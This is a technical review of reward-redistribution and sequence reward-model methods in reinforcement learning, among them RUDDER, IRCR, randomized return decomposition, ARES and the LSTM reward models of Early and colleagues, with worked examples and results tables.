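RUDDER tries to move each reward to the step at which the agent's prospects changed. An LSTM reads the episode step by step and learns to predict the final return after every step, from what has happened so far. The reward for a step is the change in this prediction:

$$\tilde r_t=\hat G_t-\hat G_{t-1},\qquad \hat G_0=0.$$

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduce the idea with somebody who repairs and sells pocket watches. Suppose a four-step episode goes as follows:

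| Step | Predicted profit after the step | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take in a watch | 2 | 2 |
| Repair it | 6 | 4 |
| Wait for the courier | 6 | 0 |
| Courier avoids the traffic | 9 | 3 |

The four rewards are 2 − 0, 6 − 2, 6 − 6 and 9 − 6. Each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so the rewards sum to the final prediction, 9. If the actual profit is 10, RUDDER adds the missing 1 as an extra reward at the end.

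With this correction, every episode has the same total reward as before. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the optimal policies therefore stay the same even if the LSTM predicts badly, although bad predictions can slow learning. The guarantee applies to undiscounted returns, which the learning algorithms in the paper assume.

They call a redistribution *optimal* if the expected sum of future redistributed rewards is zero after every step. For a given policy, they prove that this holds exactly when

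$$\mathbb E[\tilde r_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=\tilde q(s_t,a_t)-\tilde q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $\tilde q$ is the Q-value in the original delayed task. In the watch example, if 6 really is the expected profit after the repair, later news will raise the prediction as much as it lowers it on average. The expected future reward is then zero, and the agent can judge an action by averaging the immediate rewards that follow it. An LSTM with no prediction error would produce such a redistribution. Because $\tilde q$ depends on the policy, the LSTM has to keep learning as the policy improves.

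The expected value of the redistributed reward generally depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones, even when the original reward depended only on the current ones. For example, repairing a watch earns 4 if the previous prediction was 2, but only 1 if it was 5. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such a reward *second-order Markov*, since it is not Markov in the ordinary sense. The policy still doesn't need memory, because an optimal redistribution leaves the ranking of actions in each state unchanged. Under such a redistribution, the average immediate reward for an action equals its original Q-value minus an amount that depends only on the state.

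### Why RUDDER uses an LSTM

The delayed total is Markovian only if the last state contains the running total, as when the can robot has a counter on its display. A network could then predict the return by reading the counter at the end, and the earlier steps would get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. To prevent it, RUDDER's network receives the differences between consecutive states. Each new can then appears as a change of +1, and the network has to add up these changes over the episode, so some of RUDDER's need for memory comes from how it presents the data.

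Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider a feedforward network without memory, which estimates Q-values from single steps. Subtracting consecutive estimates gives step rewards in the same way, but the network makes each prediction from scratch, so its errors can look like changes in expected return. An LSTM's consecutive predictions draw on the same stored information, so their errors tend to be similar and largely cancel when subtracted. If each prediction has error variance $\sigma^2$ and consecutive errors have correlation $\rho$, the difference between predictions has error variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is $2\sigma^2$ for uncorrelated errors and $0.2\sigma^2$ for a correlation of 0.9.

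This is a reason to expect an LSTM to learn faster even when a single state contains everything relevant. It applies only to methods that subtract consecutive predictions, since a per-instance model that learns step scores directly has no differences to stabilise.

### Results from RUDDER

Arjona-Medina and colleagues first tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks, with 100 trials for each length of delay. They counted the episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the highest possible expected return.

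- In *Grid World*, the agent receives small immediate rewards for moving away from a bomb and small penalties for approaching it. If it has visited the bomb, it receives 1,000 with probability one half at the end.
- In *The Choice*, the agent chooses between two branches of a tree and then moves down the tree at random. Every node it visits adds a fixed amount to the final reward.
- In *Trace-Back*, an episode has 20 moves on a grid. Going up and then right at the start costs 50 immediately but brings 150 at the end, while any other opening brings 50 immediately and nothing later.

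RUDDER learned significantly faster than every method it was compared with, at every delay. The p-values were below $10^{-12}$, $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-17}$. Its advantage over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the delay. The other methods included Monte Carlo learning, Monte Carlo tree search and *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

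Only The Choice is plainly a delayed sum of per-instance rewards. In Grid World, the bonus depends on whether the agent has visited the bomb, so a per-instance score would be exact only if the state recorded this. In Trace-Back, position and time are enough, because an agent that is one square above the start at the second move must have gone up first. None of the competitors learned a per-instance reward model, so the results show that redistributing the reward helped, but not whether this required the LSTM.

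The second set of experiments compared RUDDER with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-learning algorithm, on 52 Atari games. Both trained for 200 million frames with the same hyperparameters, which the researchers had tuned for PPO alone. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER scored higher on 29 games and PPO on 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

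The differences were larger on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards:

| Game | RUDDER | PPO | Frames from first related action to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 192 | 56 | 200 |
| Solaris | 1,827 | 616 | 122 |
| Venture | 1,350 | 820 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 |

These are averages over only three random seeds, with ten trials each. In Bowling, RUDDER moved reward to the frames in which the player steers the ball. The researchers warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards aren't delayed, because training the LSTM takes extra time. They also warn that the LSTM struggles with extremely long sequences. For Atari, they cut episodes into chunks of 500 frames.

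### Spreading the return evenly

Gangwani and colleagues' method, iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR), gives each state-action pair the average return of the past trajectories that contained it, without using a reward network. They call this *uniform redistribution* because it divides the credit for each trajectory's return equally among its steps.

IRCR can rank steps correctly without recovering their rewards. In the earlier example, A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the evaluator reports totals of 3 for A and B, 5 for B and C, and 4 for A and C. The average returns are 3.5 for A, 4 for B and 4.5 for C, so the order is right but the gaps are half as large as the true ones. Other data can lose the order. If the only trajectories are A with C and B with B, both have a return of 4, so A and B get the same average although B is worth twice as much. IRCR recalculates the averages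 as the agent collects new trajectories, which can correct some of these errors.

Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter for the agent, so the method rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1. In continuous environments, where the same state and action rarely recur, the method stores each step with the return of its trajectory. The Q-value network then averages over similar steps.

In one demonstration, the agent had 150 steps to cross a 50-by-50 grid, and its only reward was the negative of its final distance from the goal. This reward is additive because it equals the negative of the starting distance plus the progress made at each step. Over 15,000 episodes, Q-learning with the uniform rewards outperformed Q-learning with the delayed reward. The uniform rewards became sensible along the diagonal from start to goal but remained imprecise in the far corners, which the agent didn't need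 to visit.

### Learning step rewards from random subsets

A per-instance network can instead fit the sum of its step scores to the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) contrasts this direct approach with RUDDER, which first predicts the return and then works out each step's contribution. A practical drawback of the direct approach is that a 1,000-step trajectory has only one label, and the network must score all 1,000 steps before it can make a single update from it.

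Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, score a random subset of the steps and scale up the result. If $I$ is a subset of $K$ steps from a trajectory of length $T$, their loss is

$$\mathcal L_K=\mathbb E_{\xi,I}\left[\left(G(\xi)-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right].$$

The estimate is right on average. Suppose the scores for four steps are 2, 4, 0 and 3, with a sum of 9, and $K=2$. The six possible pairs have sums of 6, 2, 5, 4, 7 and 3. Doubling them gives estimates from 4 to 14, with a mean of 9. But the squared error also penalises the spread of these estimates. Ren and colleagues prove that

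$$\mathcal L_K=\mathcal L_T+\mathbb E_\xi\left[T^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t(\hat r)\,\frac1K\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)\right],$$

where $\mathcal L_T$ is the loss for the full sum and $\operatorname{Var}_t(\hat r)$ is the variance of the scores within a trajectory. In the four-step example, the extra term is $16\times2.1875\times\tfrac13$, or about 11.7, which is exactly the variance of the six estimates.

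The extra term pushes the network towards similar scores for all steps of a trajectory. With $K=T$ it disappears. With $K=1$, the network has to predict the whole return from a single step, and for trajectories of equal length the best solution is uniform redistribution, up to a constant factor. Randomized return decomposition (RRD) covers the range between fitting a sum exactly and spreading the return evenly. Ren and colleagues argue that the extra term is useful because there are far fewer return labels than steps, so many sets of scores fit the data and some give the agent little guidance.

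The experiments used MuJoCo locomotion tasks with up to 1,000 steps. They replaced the ordinary step rewards with their sum, given at the end, so the return was additive by construction. The reward model was a two-layer network trained on random subsets of $K=64$ steps. These subsets carried no information about the order of their steps, but the network could not have used it because it scored one state and action at a time.

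Over 30 runs per task, RRD generally learned faster than RUDDER and IRCR and reached better final policies. Ren and colleagues attribute RUDDER's weaker results to the difficulty of predicting returns far in advance and to its need for data from the current policy, whereas RRD can reuse old data. They also find that IRCR's even split misses the temporal structure of the rewards.

Removing the variance penalty while keeping the random subsets lowered performance in most environments. Fitting the sum more faithfully therefore made the learned rewards less useful. Larger subsets generally worked better, but above a certain size the improvement was slight except in HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early and were the longest on average.

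### A transformer without a sense of order

In *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards*, Holmes and Chi (2025) train a transformer on a fixed dataset of episodes to predict each episode's return. The transformer gets very little information about the order of steps. To score a step, their method, ARES, keeps that step's weight in the final row of the attention matrix, sets the others to zero and runs the rest of the network. The scores don't have to add up to the return, and Holmes and Chi acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of the scores' quality.

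Transformers usually receive a *positional encoding*, which marks each step's place in the sequence. ARES had none. It used a causal mask, which hides later steps from earlier ones. With several layers, this mask can reveal order indirectly, but ARES had only one attention block. In that block, the last step's output is a weighted average over the whole episode, so the mask doesn't affect it. Each step's key and value depend only on that step, so swapping two earlier steps leaves the average and the predicted return unchanged. The prediction can reflect order only through which step came last and whatever the states reveal. For example, "key, treasure, exit" and "treasure, key, exit" would get the same prediction if the states didn't record the key. Holmes and Chi themselves suggest adding positional encoding, and possibly using a larger transformer, for non-Markovian rewards.

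The architecture is also poorly suited to predicting sums, because the attention weights add up to one. Repeating an episode therefore doubles the return but leaves the prediction unchanged. In CartPole, where an optimal episode has 500 steps and a return of 500, the network has to estimate an episode's length from its states.

After training, ARES stores the transformer's scores in a table of states and actions. The agent looks up the entries nearest to its current state and action, so it learns from a per-instance reward. Holmes and Chi tested this in 13 combinations of environment and learning algorithm, with the whole return delayed to the end. With data from an agent's training run, learning with ARES came fairly close to learning with immediate rewards in ten combinations. With small datasets of random behaviour, it did better than learning with the delayed reward in seven, roughly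 the same in four and worse in two.

ARES did poorly on HalfCheetah, and Holmes and Chi didn't compare it with RUDDER, IRCR or RRD. They mistakenly say that IRCR and RRD had not been tested on fully delayed rewards. The results show that a transformer with almost no information about the order of steps can produce useful rewards, but without those comparisons they don't show that it does better than a two-layer network that scores single steps.

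### Causal tests and explanations in 2026

A preprint from October 2026, *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, tests RUDDER on a version of the watch-repair task in which one decision at the start determines a return that arrives 50 steps later. The preprint's own method, VCBM, counts how often each part of the state changes after each action. It classifies a part as controlled by the agent if it changes significantly more often after one action than after the other, and as noise if it changes equally often after both. VCBM then keeps a running average of the return for each decision that the agent controls.

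VCBM reached a 95% rate of correct decisions after a mean of 1,532 episodes over 20 random seeds, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER, a statistically significant difference. VCBM's slowest run took 7,757 episodes, so the other 19 averaged about 1,205. VCBM also identified the true causal structure in every run.

The task suits VCBM very well because it has two actions, a handful of state variables and a single important decision. The state includes a flag for whether the watch has been repaired, so the method needs no memory of earlier steps. The preprint uses retrieval from an episodic memory only in a separate experiment with a language-model agent. That experiment had one seed per method and no comparison with RUDDER. The advantage over RUDDER is therefore evidence for causal tests and simple averages, not for retrieval.

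In *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026), the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a trajectory, identifies the earlier events that contributed to each result, and gives each event a weight. The method drops events below a threshold and divides the reward among the rest in proportion to their weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.15, a reward of 10 becomes 7.5 for the first event and 2.5 for the second. If still earlier events contributed to one of these events, the method can pass its share back to them. The total reward stays the same.

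One test used Crafter, a game in which players gather resources and make tools, with all technology rewards combined into a single reward at the end. PPO scored close to random play. LaRe, which uses a language model to design features and then learns to predict returns from them, did better. The explanation method beat LaRe at every episode length from 150 to 1,000 steps, and at 1,000 steps its score was about twice as high. Its language model receives the events in order, but it also has knowledge from its training, such as what a tool is for. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

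### What memory adds when rewards are per-instance

RRD provides the clearest evidence that additive tasks don't require a sequence model. It worked on trajectories of up to 1,000 steps with a network that took only one step as input at a time, and it generally beat RUDDER, which uses an LSTM. That comparison doesn't show that memory was harmful, because RUDDER also differed from RRD in its loss, in subtracting predictions and in its need for recent data. A fairer test would keep these the same and only add or remove the memory.

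In the MuJoCo experiments, recovering the original step rewards was enough to remove the delay, because the researchers had created it by withholding those rewards. In other tasks, even the correct step rewards come after the actions that caused them. In Bowling, for example, the game awards points only at the end of the episode, but the player steers the ball before it hits the pins. A per-instance model that assigns all the reward to the step when the pins fall can predict every return correctly and still leave a delay between steering the ball and receiving the reward. RUDDER can reward the steering because the expected score changes at that point.

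Moving credit earlier doesn't require memory either. If the state includes the ball's position and direction, a feedforward network can predict the score from it, and the changes in its predictions will also reward good steering. A per-instance model can move credit earlier too, even without being designed to. When good steering and falling pins always occur together, the totals are consistent with either one earning the points, and RRD's variance penalty will divide the credit between them. An LSTM may still make the predictions steadier, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue. For additive tasks, the case for a sequence model depends on whether it speeds up learning, and none of these comparisons isolates that effect.

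## Experiments where the reward depends on time or earlier events

When the reward for a step depends on the time or on earlier events, a sequence model may be able to represent it where a per-instance model can't. But the sequence model still has to learn what to remember from labels that give only each trajectory's total reward. Early and colleagues tested whether it does by training three LSTM models and one per-instance network on the same labelled trajectories. They computed the labels from reward functions they had written themselves, so they could check each model's predicted reward for every step as well as its predicted returns.

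### Four ways to score a step

Each model passes the state and action at step $t$ through a small network that outputs a list of features, $f_t$. Each model also ends in a small network $H$ that outputs a single number. In the three LSTM models, the LSTM reads the features in order and outputs a vector $h_t$ after each step. The models differ in what $H$ receives and in how they use its output:

| Model | Predicted reward for step $t$ | Predicted return |
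|---|---|---|
| Independent network | $H(f_t)$ | sum of the rewards |
| Embedding Space LSTM | $H(h_t)-H(h_{t-1})$ | $H(h_T)$ |
| Instance Space LSTM | $H(h_t)$ | sum of the rewards |
| Skip-connection LSTM | $H(h_t,f_t)$ | sum of the rewards |

The independent network is a per-instance reward model. For the first step, the Embedding Space LSTM subtracts 0.

Suppose $H$ outputs 4 after the first step and 7 after the second. In the Embedding Space LSTM, these outputs are running totals, so the second step's reward is 3 and the trajectory's return is 7. In the Instance Space LSTM, they are rewards, so the second step's reward is 7 and the return is 11. Early and colleagues subtract consecutive totals in the Embedding Space LSTM only after training, so the resulting step rewards are not checked during training.

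In the Key task, the plain Instance Space LSTM's vector has to encode both whether the agent has the key and whether it is currently in the treasure zone. With the skip connection, $H$ can get the position from $f_t$, so the vector only has to encode whether the agent has the key. The skip-connection LSTM is in effect the independent network with a memory added, so comparing these two models is cleanest.

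### A visible switch and a hidden one

Early and colleagues first tried the models on three toy datasets, each with 5,000 sequences of 10 to 20 steps. The model receives two numbers at each step, and the return is the sum of the step rewards.

- In *Toggle Switch*, a step shows a value and the position of a switch. The step earns the value if the switch is on and nothing if it is off.
- In *Push Switch*, a step shows a value and whether somebody presses a button. Each press flips a switch that the model can't see, and the position of that switch decides whether the value counts.
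- In *Dial*, a step shows a value and how far a hidden dial turns. The step earns the value multiplied by the dial's new reading.

The table gives mean squared errors over ten repeats, with the error in the return first and the error in the step rewards second.

| Model | Toggle Switch | Push Switch | Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent network | 0.030 / 0.002 | 3.337 / 0.086 | 5.489 / 0.954 |
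| Embedding Space LSTM | 0.008 / 0.003 | 0.663 / 0.206 | 0.434 / 0.244 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 0.062 / 0.004 | 0.262 / 0.021 | 0.111 / 0.026 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.140 / 0.012 | 0.121 / 0.022 |

Toggle Switch and Push Switch have nearly the same reward rule, but only Toggle Switch shows the switch's position, so comparing them is a small test of state augmentation. The independent network's return error was 0.030 with the switch visible and 3.337 with it hidden. The best LSTM reduced the error on the hidden version to 0.140, so learning the switch's position worked well, but not quite as well as seeing it. This comparison is rough because the two datasets also differ in other ways. For Dial, the missing observation is the dial's reading.

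Toggle Switch also tests the effect of changing only the memory, with the same loss, on an additive task, which the comparisons between RUDDER and RRD do not. Memory made little difference. The skip-connection LSTM had the lowest errors and the plain Instance Space LSTM the highest, but the standard errors of the independent network and the plain LSTM were nearly as large as their return errors. The dataset is very simple, though, and the results show only final accuracy, not learning speed.

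### Five tasks with something missing from the state

In four of the five main tasks, an agent moves around a square with sides of length 1 for 100 steps. Each move shifts it by 0.1 plus a little random noise, and the agent can also stay still. The reward model's only input is the agent's position. The fifth task is a modified version of Lunar Lander, a standard test environment in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it. The state includes the craft's position, velocity, angle and rotation speed, and whether each leg touches the ground.

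The hidden state in each task follows from the reward function, and so does the observation that would have given a per-instance model the right form:

| Task | Reward | Hidden state | Sufficient addition to the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 per step in the treasure zone up to step 50, +1 afterwards | steps elapsed | the time, or one bit for "past step 50" |
| Moving | +1 per step in a treasure zone that slides left and right | the zone's left edge and velocity | the left edge, or the time |
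| Key | +1 per step in the treasure zone once the agent has the key | whether the agent has the key | one bit for the key |
| Charger | the current charge per step in the treasure zone | the charge, from 0 to 1 | the charge |
| Lunar Lander | for standing on the pad for up to 50 steps, then for taking off and hovering | steps spent on the pad, up to 50 | one bit for "50 steps completed" |

The added information is sometimes less than the full hidden state. In Moving, the reward depends only on where the zone is now, and the velocity is needed only to work out where it will be next. In Lunar Lander, the reward depends only on whether the count has reached 50, but a designer who supplies that one bit still has to keep the full count.

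Charger is harder than Key because the reward depends on how long the agent charged earlier. Each step in the charging area adds 0.02 to the charge, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that charges to 0.48 and spends 70 steps in the treasure zone earns 33.6. One that charges to 0.92 and spends 48 steps there earns about 44.2, and one that keeps charging after reaching 1 and has only 30 steps left earns 30. Below the maximum, an agent that charges first earns 0.02 times the number of charging steps times the number of treasure steps. Doubling both step counts should therefore quadruple the return, whereas a sum of independent scores for the two places would only double.

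For the tasks in the square, Early and colleagues generated trajectories from random actions and kept 5,000 per task. They limited the number of similar trajectories in each dataset so that it covered a wide range of returns. In Timer, for example, at most ten trajectories could share the same counts of treasure steps before and after the change at step 50. Random actions would have taken too long to produce useful Lunar Lander data, so they reused 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the true reward.

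### Predicting the return

All three LSTM models predicted returns better than the independent network on every task. These are mean squared errors on trajectories that the models hadn't trained on:

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent network | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
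| Instance Space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |

Taking square roots gives the typical errors in points of return. On Timer, where returns can range from −50 to 50, the independent network was typically off by about 11 points and the skip-connection LSTM by less than 1. On Key, the typical errors were about 2.8 and 0.6 points. The Lunar Lander figures use returns divided by 100, so 2.297 and 0.501 correspond to typical errors of about 152 and 71 points.

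The independent network can't tell two visits to the same position apart, so more training wouldn't have closed the gap on Timer or Key.

Moving remained the hardest of the tasks in the square, even for the best model. One likely reason is that the model must track time accurately throughout the episode. The zone is 0.2 wide and moves by 0.02 per step, so misjudging the time by three steps misplaces it by nearly a third of its width. In Timer, the same mistake matters only around step 50. Early and colleagues' plots of the learned rewards for Moving show that the model tracked the zone but was imprecise at its left and right edges.

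The Embedding Space LSTM was the best at predicting returns on Key and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues attribute this to the model not having to express the return as a sum of rewards.

### Good totals with bad step rewards

The step rewards look quite different. The Lunar Lander column is again for scaled rewards, and its numbers are in units of 0.00001.

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
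|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent network | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Instance Space LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

On Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander, the plain Instance Space LSTM was no more accurate than the network without memory. On Lunar Lander, the skip-connection LSTM also barely differed from the network without memory, given the two results' standard errors of 1.032 and 0.861. Key and Charger were the only tasks where both models that add up learned rewards clearly improved on the network without memory.

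A model can predict the return accurately but the step rewards poorly, because errors can cancel. Let $e_t$ be the error at step $t$. The step error is the average of $e_t^2$, but the return error is the square of the sum of all the $e_t$. If the errors averaged zero and were unrelated from step to step, the return error over 100 steps would be about 100 times the step error. For the independent network on Timer, this estimate is 21.7, but the actual return error was 130.8. Its errors add up because it gives an agent that stays in the treasure zone the same wrong score at every step. For the Instance Space LSTM, the estimate is 26.3 and the actual return error was 7.3, so its errors largely cancelled.

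Training on totals favors this kind of cancellation, and an LSTM can produce it in more ways than the independent network can. An LSTM can give the same position different scores at different times, which the independent network cannot do, so many more sets of step rewards fit the same labels. For instance, it could give 2 points at every other step in the treasure zone instead of 1 point at every step.

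On Timer, the Instance Space LSTM has to fit both the time and whether the agent is in the zone into a vector with only two entries. With the skip connection, the vector only has to record the time. The step error on Timer was 0.073 with the skip connection and 0.263 without it. On Moving, the errors were 0.026 and 0.069, respectively.

The step error can also make the independent network look better than it is. On Timer, a model that scored every position 0 would be wrong by 1 at each step inside the treasure zone and exactly right elsewhere. If the agent spent 21.7% of its time in the zone, that model's step error would be 0.217, the same as the independent network's, even though an agent could learn nothing from its scores.

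The Embedding Space LSTM fails for a different reason. In the first four tasks every trajectory has exactly 100 steps, so the training loss depends only on the output of $H$ after step 100, and its earlier outputs can be anything. Suppose a trajectory has three steps with a true reward of 1 each, and $H$ outputs 20, then −5, then 3. The final output is the correct return, so the loss is zero, but the differences give rewards of 20, −25 and 8, with a mean squared error of 362. The toy sequences varied in length, so the loss there depended on outputs of $H$ after anything from 10 to 20 steps, which may be why the step errors were so much smaller. The errors also varied a lot between training runs. On Timer, the standard error of the 101.8 is 60.35.

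RUDDER avoids this problem by training its LSTM to predict the return after every step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a closely related problem in reward models that learn to evaluate partial solutions from labels on complete ones. Such a model could attend only to the last partial solution, which is the complete one, and might then evaluate the earlier ones incorrectly.

### What the LSTMs had learned to remember

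Early and colleagues plotted the two-entry vectors as points on a plane to compare them with the true hidden states, using the most accurate of the ten training runs for each model. On Timer, the skip-connection LSTM arranged the time steps along a curve, with few points around step 50, when the treasure changes value. On Key, the points with and without the key formed separate regions. On Lunar Lander, the points separated according to whether the craft had completed its 50 steps on the pad. The divisions were less clear for the other two LSTMs.

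They then wrote trajectories by hand to see whether the vector changed at the right moments. In one trajectory for the Key task, the agent passes through the treasure zone, fetches the key and comes back. The vector moved, as it should, from the region for "no key, outside the treasure zone" to the one for "no key, inside" and later to the regions for having the key.

The LSTM failed on another trajectory, in which the agent goes to the treasure zone without the key and stays there for the rest of the episode, so the true return is 0. The LSTM's vector slowly drifted from the region for "no key" to the region for "key". Early and colleagues suspect that their dataset caused this. They had made sure that it included trajectories without the key, with the key but no treasure, and with both, but they had not done the same for long stays in the treasure zone without the key. In the resulting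 data, long stays there were associated with having the key.

This model's step error on Key is 0.001, so a model with an excellent average can still make a mistake that an agent might exploit by waiting in the wrong place. The architecture could represent the rule, but there were too few examples to distinguish having the key from having been near the treasure for a while. The researchers suggest that a fourth quota for treasure without a key might have helped.

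### Training agents on the learned rewards

Early and colleagues next tested whether agents could learn from these rewards, with the LSTM's vector added to what the agents observed. They used two standard learning algorithms, a deep Q-network (which estimates Q-values with a neural network) for 400 episodes on the tasks in the square and soft actor-critic for 800 episodes on Lunar Lander. They judged the agents by the true reward.

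The comparison agents trained on the true reward, some with the true hidden state and others without it. The agents without the hidden state did poorly, as expected.

Of the three LSTM models, the one with the skip connection produced the best agents. Overall, their performance was closest to that of agents with the true reward and true hidden state, and they outperformed those agents on Timer and Lunar Lander.

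In Lunar Lander, agents using any of the three LSTM models learned to stay on the pad and reliably earned the maximum of 49 points for it, although those using the Embedding Space LSTM took much longer. Only agents using the skip-connection LSTM reliably learned to take off again and hover, which earned them up to about 200 points. Agents using the other two LSTMs almost never earned any points for hovering. The skip-connection agents also did better than agents trained on the true reward in every part of the task, most clearly in hovering.

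The best agents came from a reward model whose step rewards on Lunar Lander were no more accurate than the independent network's. Early and colleagues examined how one of these models scored different positions and found several departures from the true reward that would help an agent, though they count as errors in the table of step rewards. The model gave higher rewards in the upper half of the hover zone, where a craft is less likely to drop out, although the true reward is the same throughout the zone. It also gave small negative rewards near the edges of the environment, where episodes end early, and moderate rewards in a funnel-shaped region leading from the pad up to the hover zone.

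The learned memory could also be part of the explanation, as Early and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for agents to use than the true hidden state. On Timer, the true hidden state is a count that runs to 100, which the agent receives alongside coordinates between 0 and 1. The entries of the LSTM's vector always lie between −1 and 1, and its vectors already separate the steps before the change from those after it. The experiments changed the rewards and the memory together, so they don't show how much each contributed. An agent given the true rewards and the LSTM's vector would have shown this.

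Results from an earlier version of the paper, which had four tasks, also suggest that step error is a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. Early and colleagues report that on Timer, agents using the plain Instance Space LSTM also outperformed agents using the true reward, although the LSTM's step error was slightly higher than the independent network's.

The experiments don't include an agent trained on the independent network's rewards. On Key, such an agent would probably go straight to the treasure and earn nothing. The outcome on Lunar Lander is harder to predict, because the state reveals a lot about which stage of the task the craft is in, and the independent network's step rewards were about as accurate as the best LSTM's. An agent with those rewards and a suitable memory might have learned part of the task, or it might have stayed on the pad indefinitely. Without that comparison,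 the evidence that memory in the reward model produces better agents is indirect.

### Swapping the labels

People make mistakes when they rate behaviour, so Early and colleagues repeated the training with some of the labels swapped between trajectories. The fraction of swapped labels ranged from none to half. They used the four tasks in the square, with three repeats, and left out Lunar Lander because training took too long.

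Accuracy declined as the noise increased, but the skip-connection LSTM still predicted returns and step rewards best in most cases. Except for step error on Timer, at least 30% of its labels had to be swapped before it did as badly as the independent network with perfect labels. The researchers think Timer's mixture of positive and negative rewards makes the effect of noise especially unpredictable.

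A simple calculation shows why swapping does less damage than one might expect. If a fraction $p$ of the labels come from other trajectories at random, the average label for a trajectory with true return $G$ is

$$(1-p)\,G+p\,\bar G,$$

where $\bar G$ is the mean return in the dataset. With $p=0.3$ and a mean of 10, trajectories worth 40 and 20 get average labels of 31 and 17. The labels shrink towards the mean but keep their order, so a model with enough data can still learn which behaviour is better.

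Human evaluators may make systematic mistakes that more data wouldn't correct. For example, if they regularly failed to notice whether the agent had the key, the average label for "treasure without key" would move towards the label for "treasure with key". Early and colleagues name two further differences between their labels and human ones, neither of which the experiments tested. People find it easier to compare trajectories than to put an exact number on each, and their time is expensive, so real datasets would have far fewer labels.

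### Help from knowing the answer

The researchers designed the tasks and used their knowledge of them in several choices. For example, they gave the LSTM vectors two entries because they knew that two numbers were enough to represent the hidden state in every task, and this also made the vectors easy to plot. With an unknown reward, a researcher would have to choose the size another way, such as by comparing errors on returns that the models hadn't trained on. But the model with the lowest error on returns doesn't always predict step rewards best. On Dial, the plain Instance Space LSTM predicted returns slightly better than the skip-connection version and step rewards slightly worse.

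On Lunar Lander, the models at first predicted many negative rewards, so their positive predictions had to be too large to reach the right totals. Because the true rewards were never negative, Early and colleagues changed the output layer to discourage negative predictions. This improved all the LSTM models, but some training runs still got stuck at a return error of about 2.1. The independent network's error never fell below that level.

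The Lunar Lander results in both tables therefore average only the best five of ten runs for each model, which the researchers chose by step error. Calculating step error requires the true rewards, but someone who had only returns could still notice that a run was stuck and discard it, so the selection is more realistic than it sounds. Still, the tables show only what the LSTMs achieved when training went well, and training on 500-step episodes from totals alone often went badly.

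The researchers also trained each reward model only once, on a fixed dataset. In practice, an agent that learns from the rewards starts to behave in new ways, and people can label its new trajectories and use them to update the model. That could fix mistakes such as the drifting key, because an agent that waited in the treasure zone without a key would soon receive a label of 0. Early and colleagues list repeated training, human labels and tasks with image observations as future work.

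Early and colleagues suggest that a holiday-planning agent could learn from customers' star ratings, which give extra weight to the best moment and the end of a trip. A sequence model could learn this bias, and an agent trained on it might then concentrate its effort on the best moment and the last day. Predicting the ratings accurately doesn't settle whether the agent should do this or aim for a holiday that is good throughout. Early and colleagues leave that question open, but argue that the reward model has to include the bias in either case.

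### Sequence reward models since 2022

Later researchers mostly changed the architecture and the type of label. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that most work still assumed independent step rewards, and lists the LSTM models among the few exceptions. As an alternative, it suggests using a recurrent network to learn a state representation that makes the rewards Markovian, and reports that no known work had explored this.

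*Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces the LSTM with a transformer and learns from comparisons between segments of behaviour. It also uses the LSTM approach as a baseline on human labels. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a general shift in preference-based learning from step-by-step rewards to sequence models, mainly transformers. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* studies the related case where a reward belongs to a sequence of actions within a longer trajectory.

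Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, represent memory explicitly as a reward machine instead of as a vector of numbers. They learn the machine from states and information about a policy, without observing rewards, event labels or machine states. They work out which trajectories contain enough information to identify the machine, and extend the method to query continuations of particular trajectories. In the Key task, for example, a useful query would be to continue a trajectory that has reached the treasure without the key. Their demonstrations are grid worlds, so the method has not been tested on continuous motion like that in Lunar Lander.

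Memory can also make a reward model worse. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that agents controlling simulated MuJoCo robots do better with rewards from a per-instance network than with rewards from the Preference Transformer. The standard reward at each step of these locomotion tasks depends on what the robot is doing at that step, so a transformer may gain little from the history.

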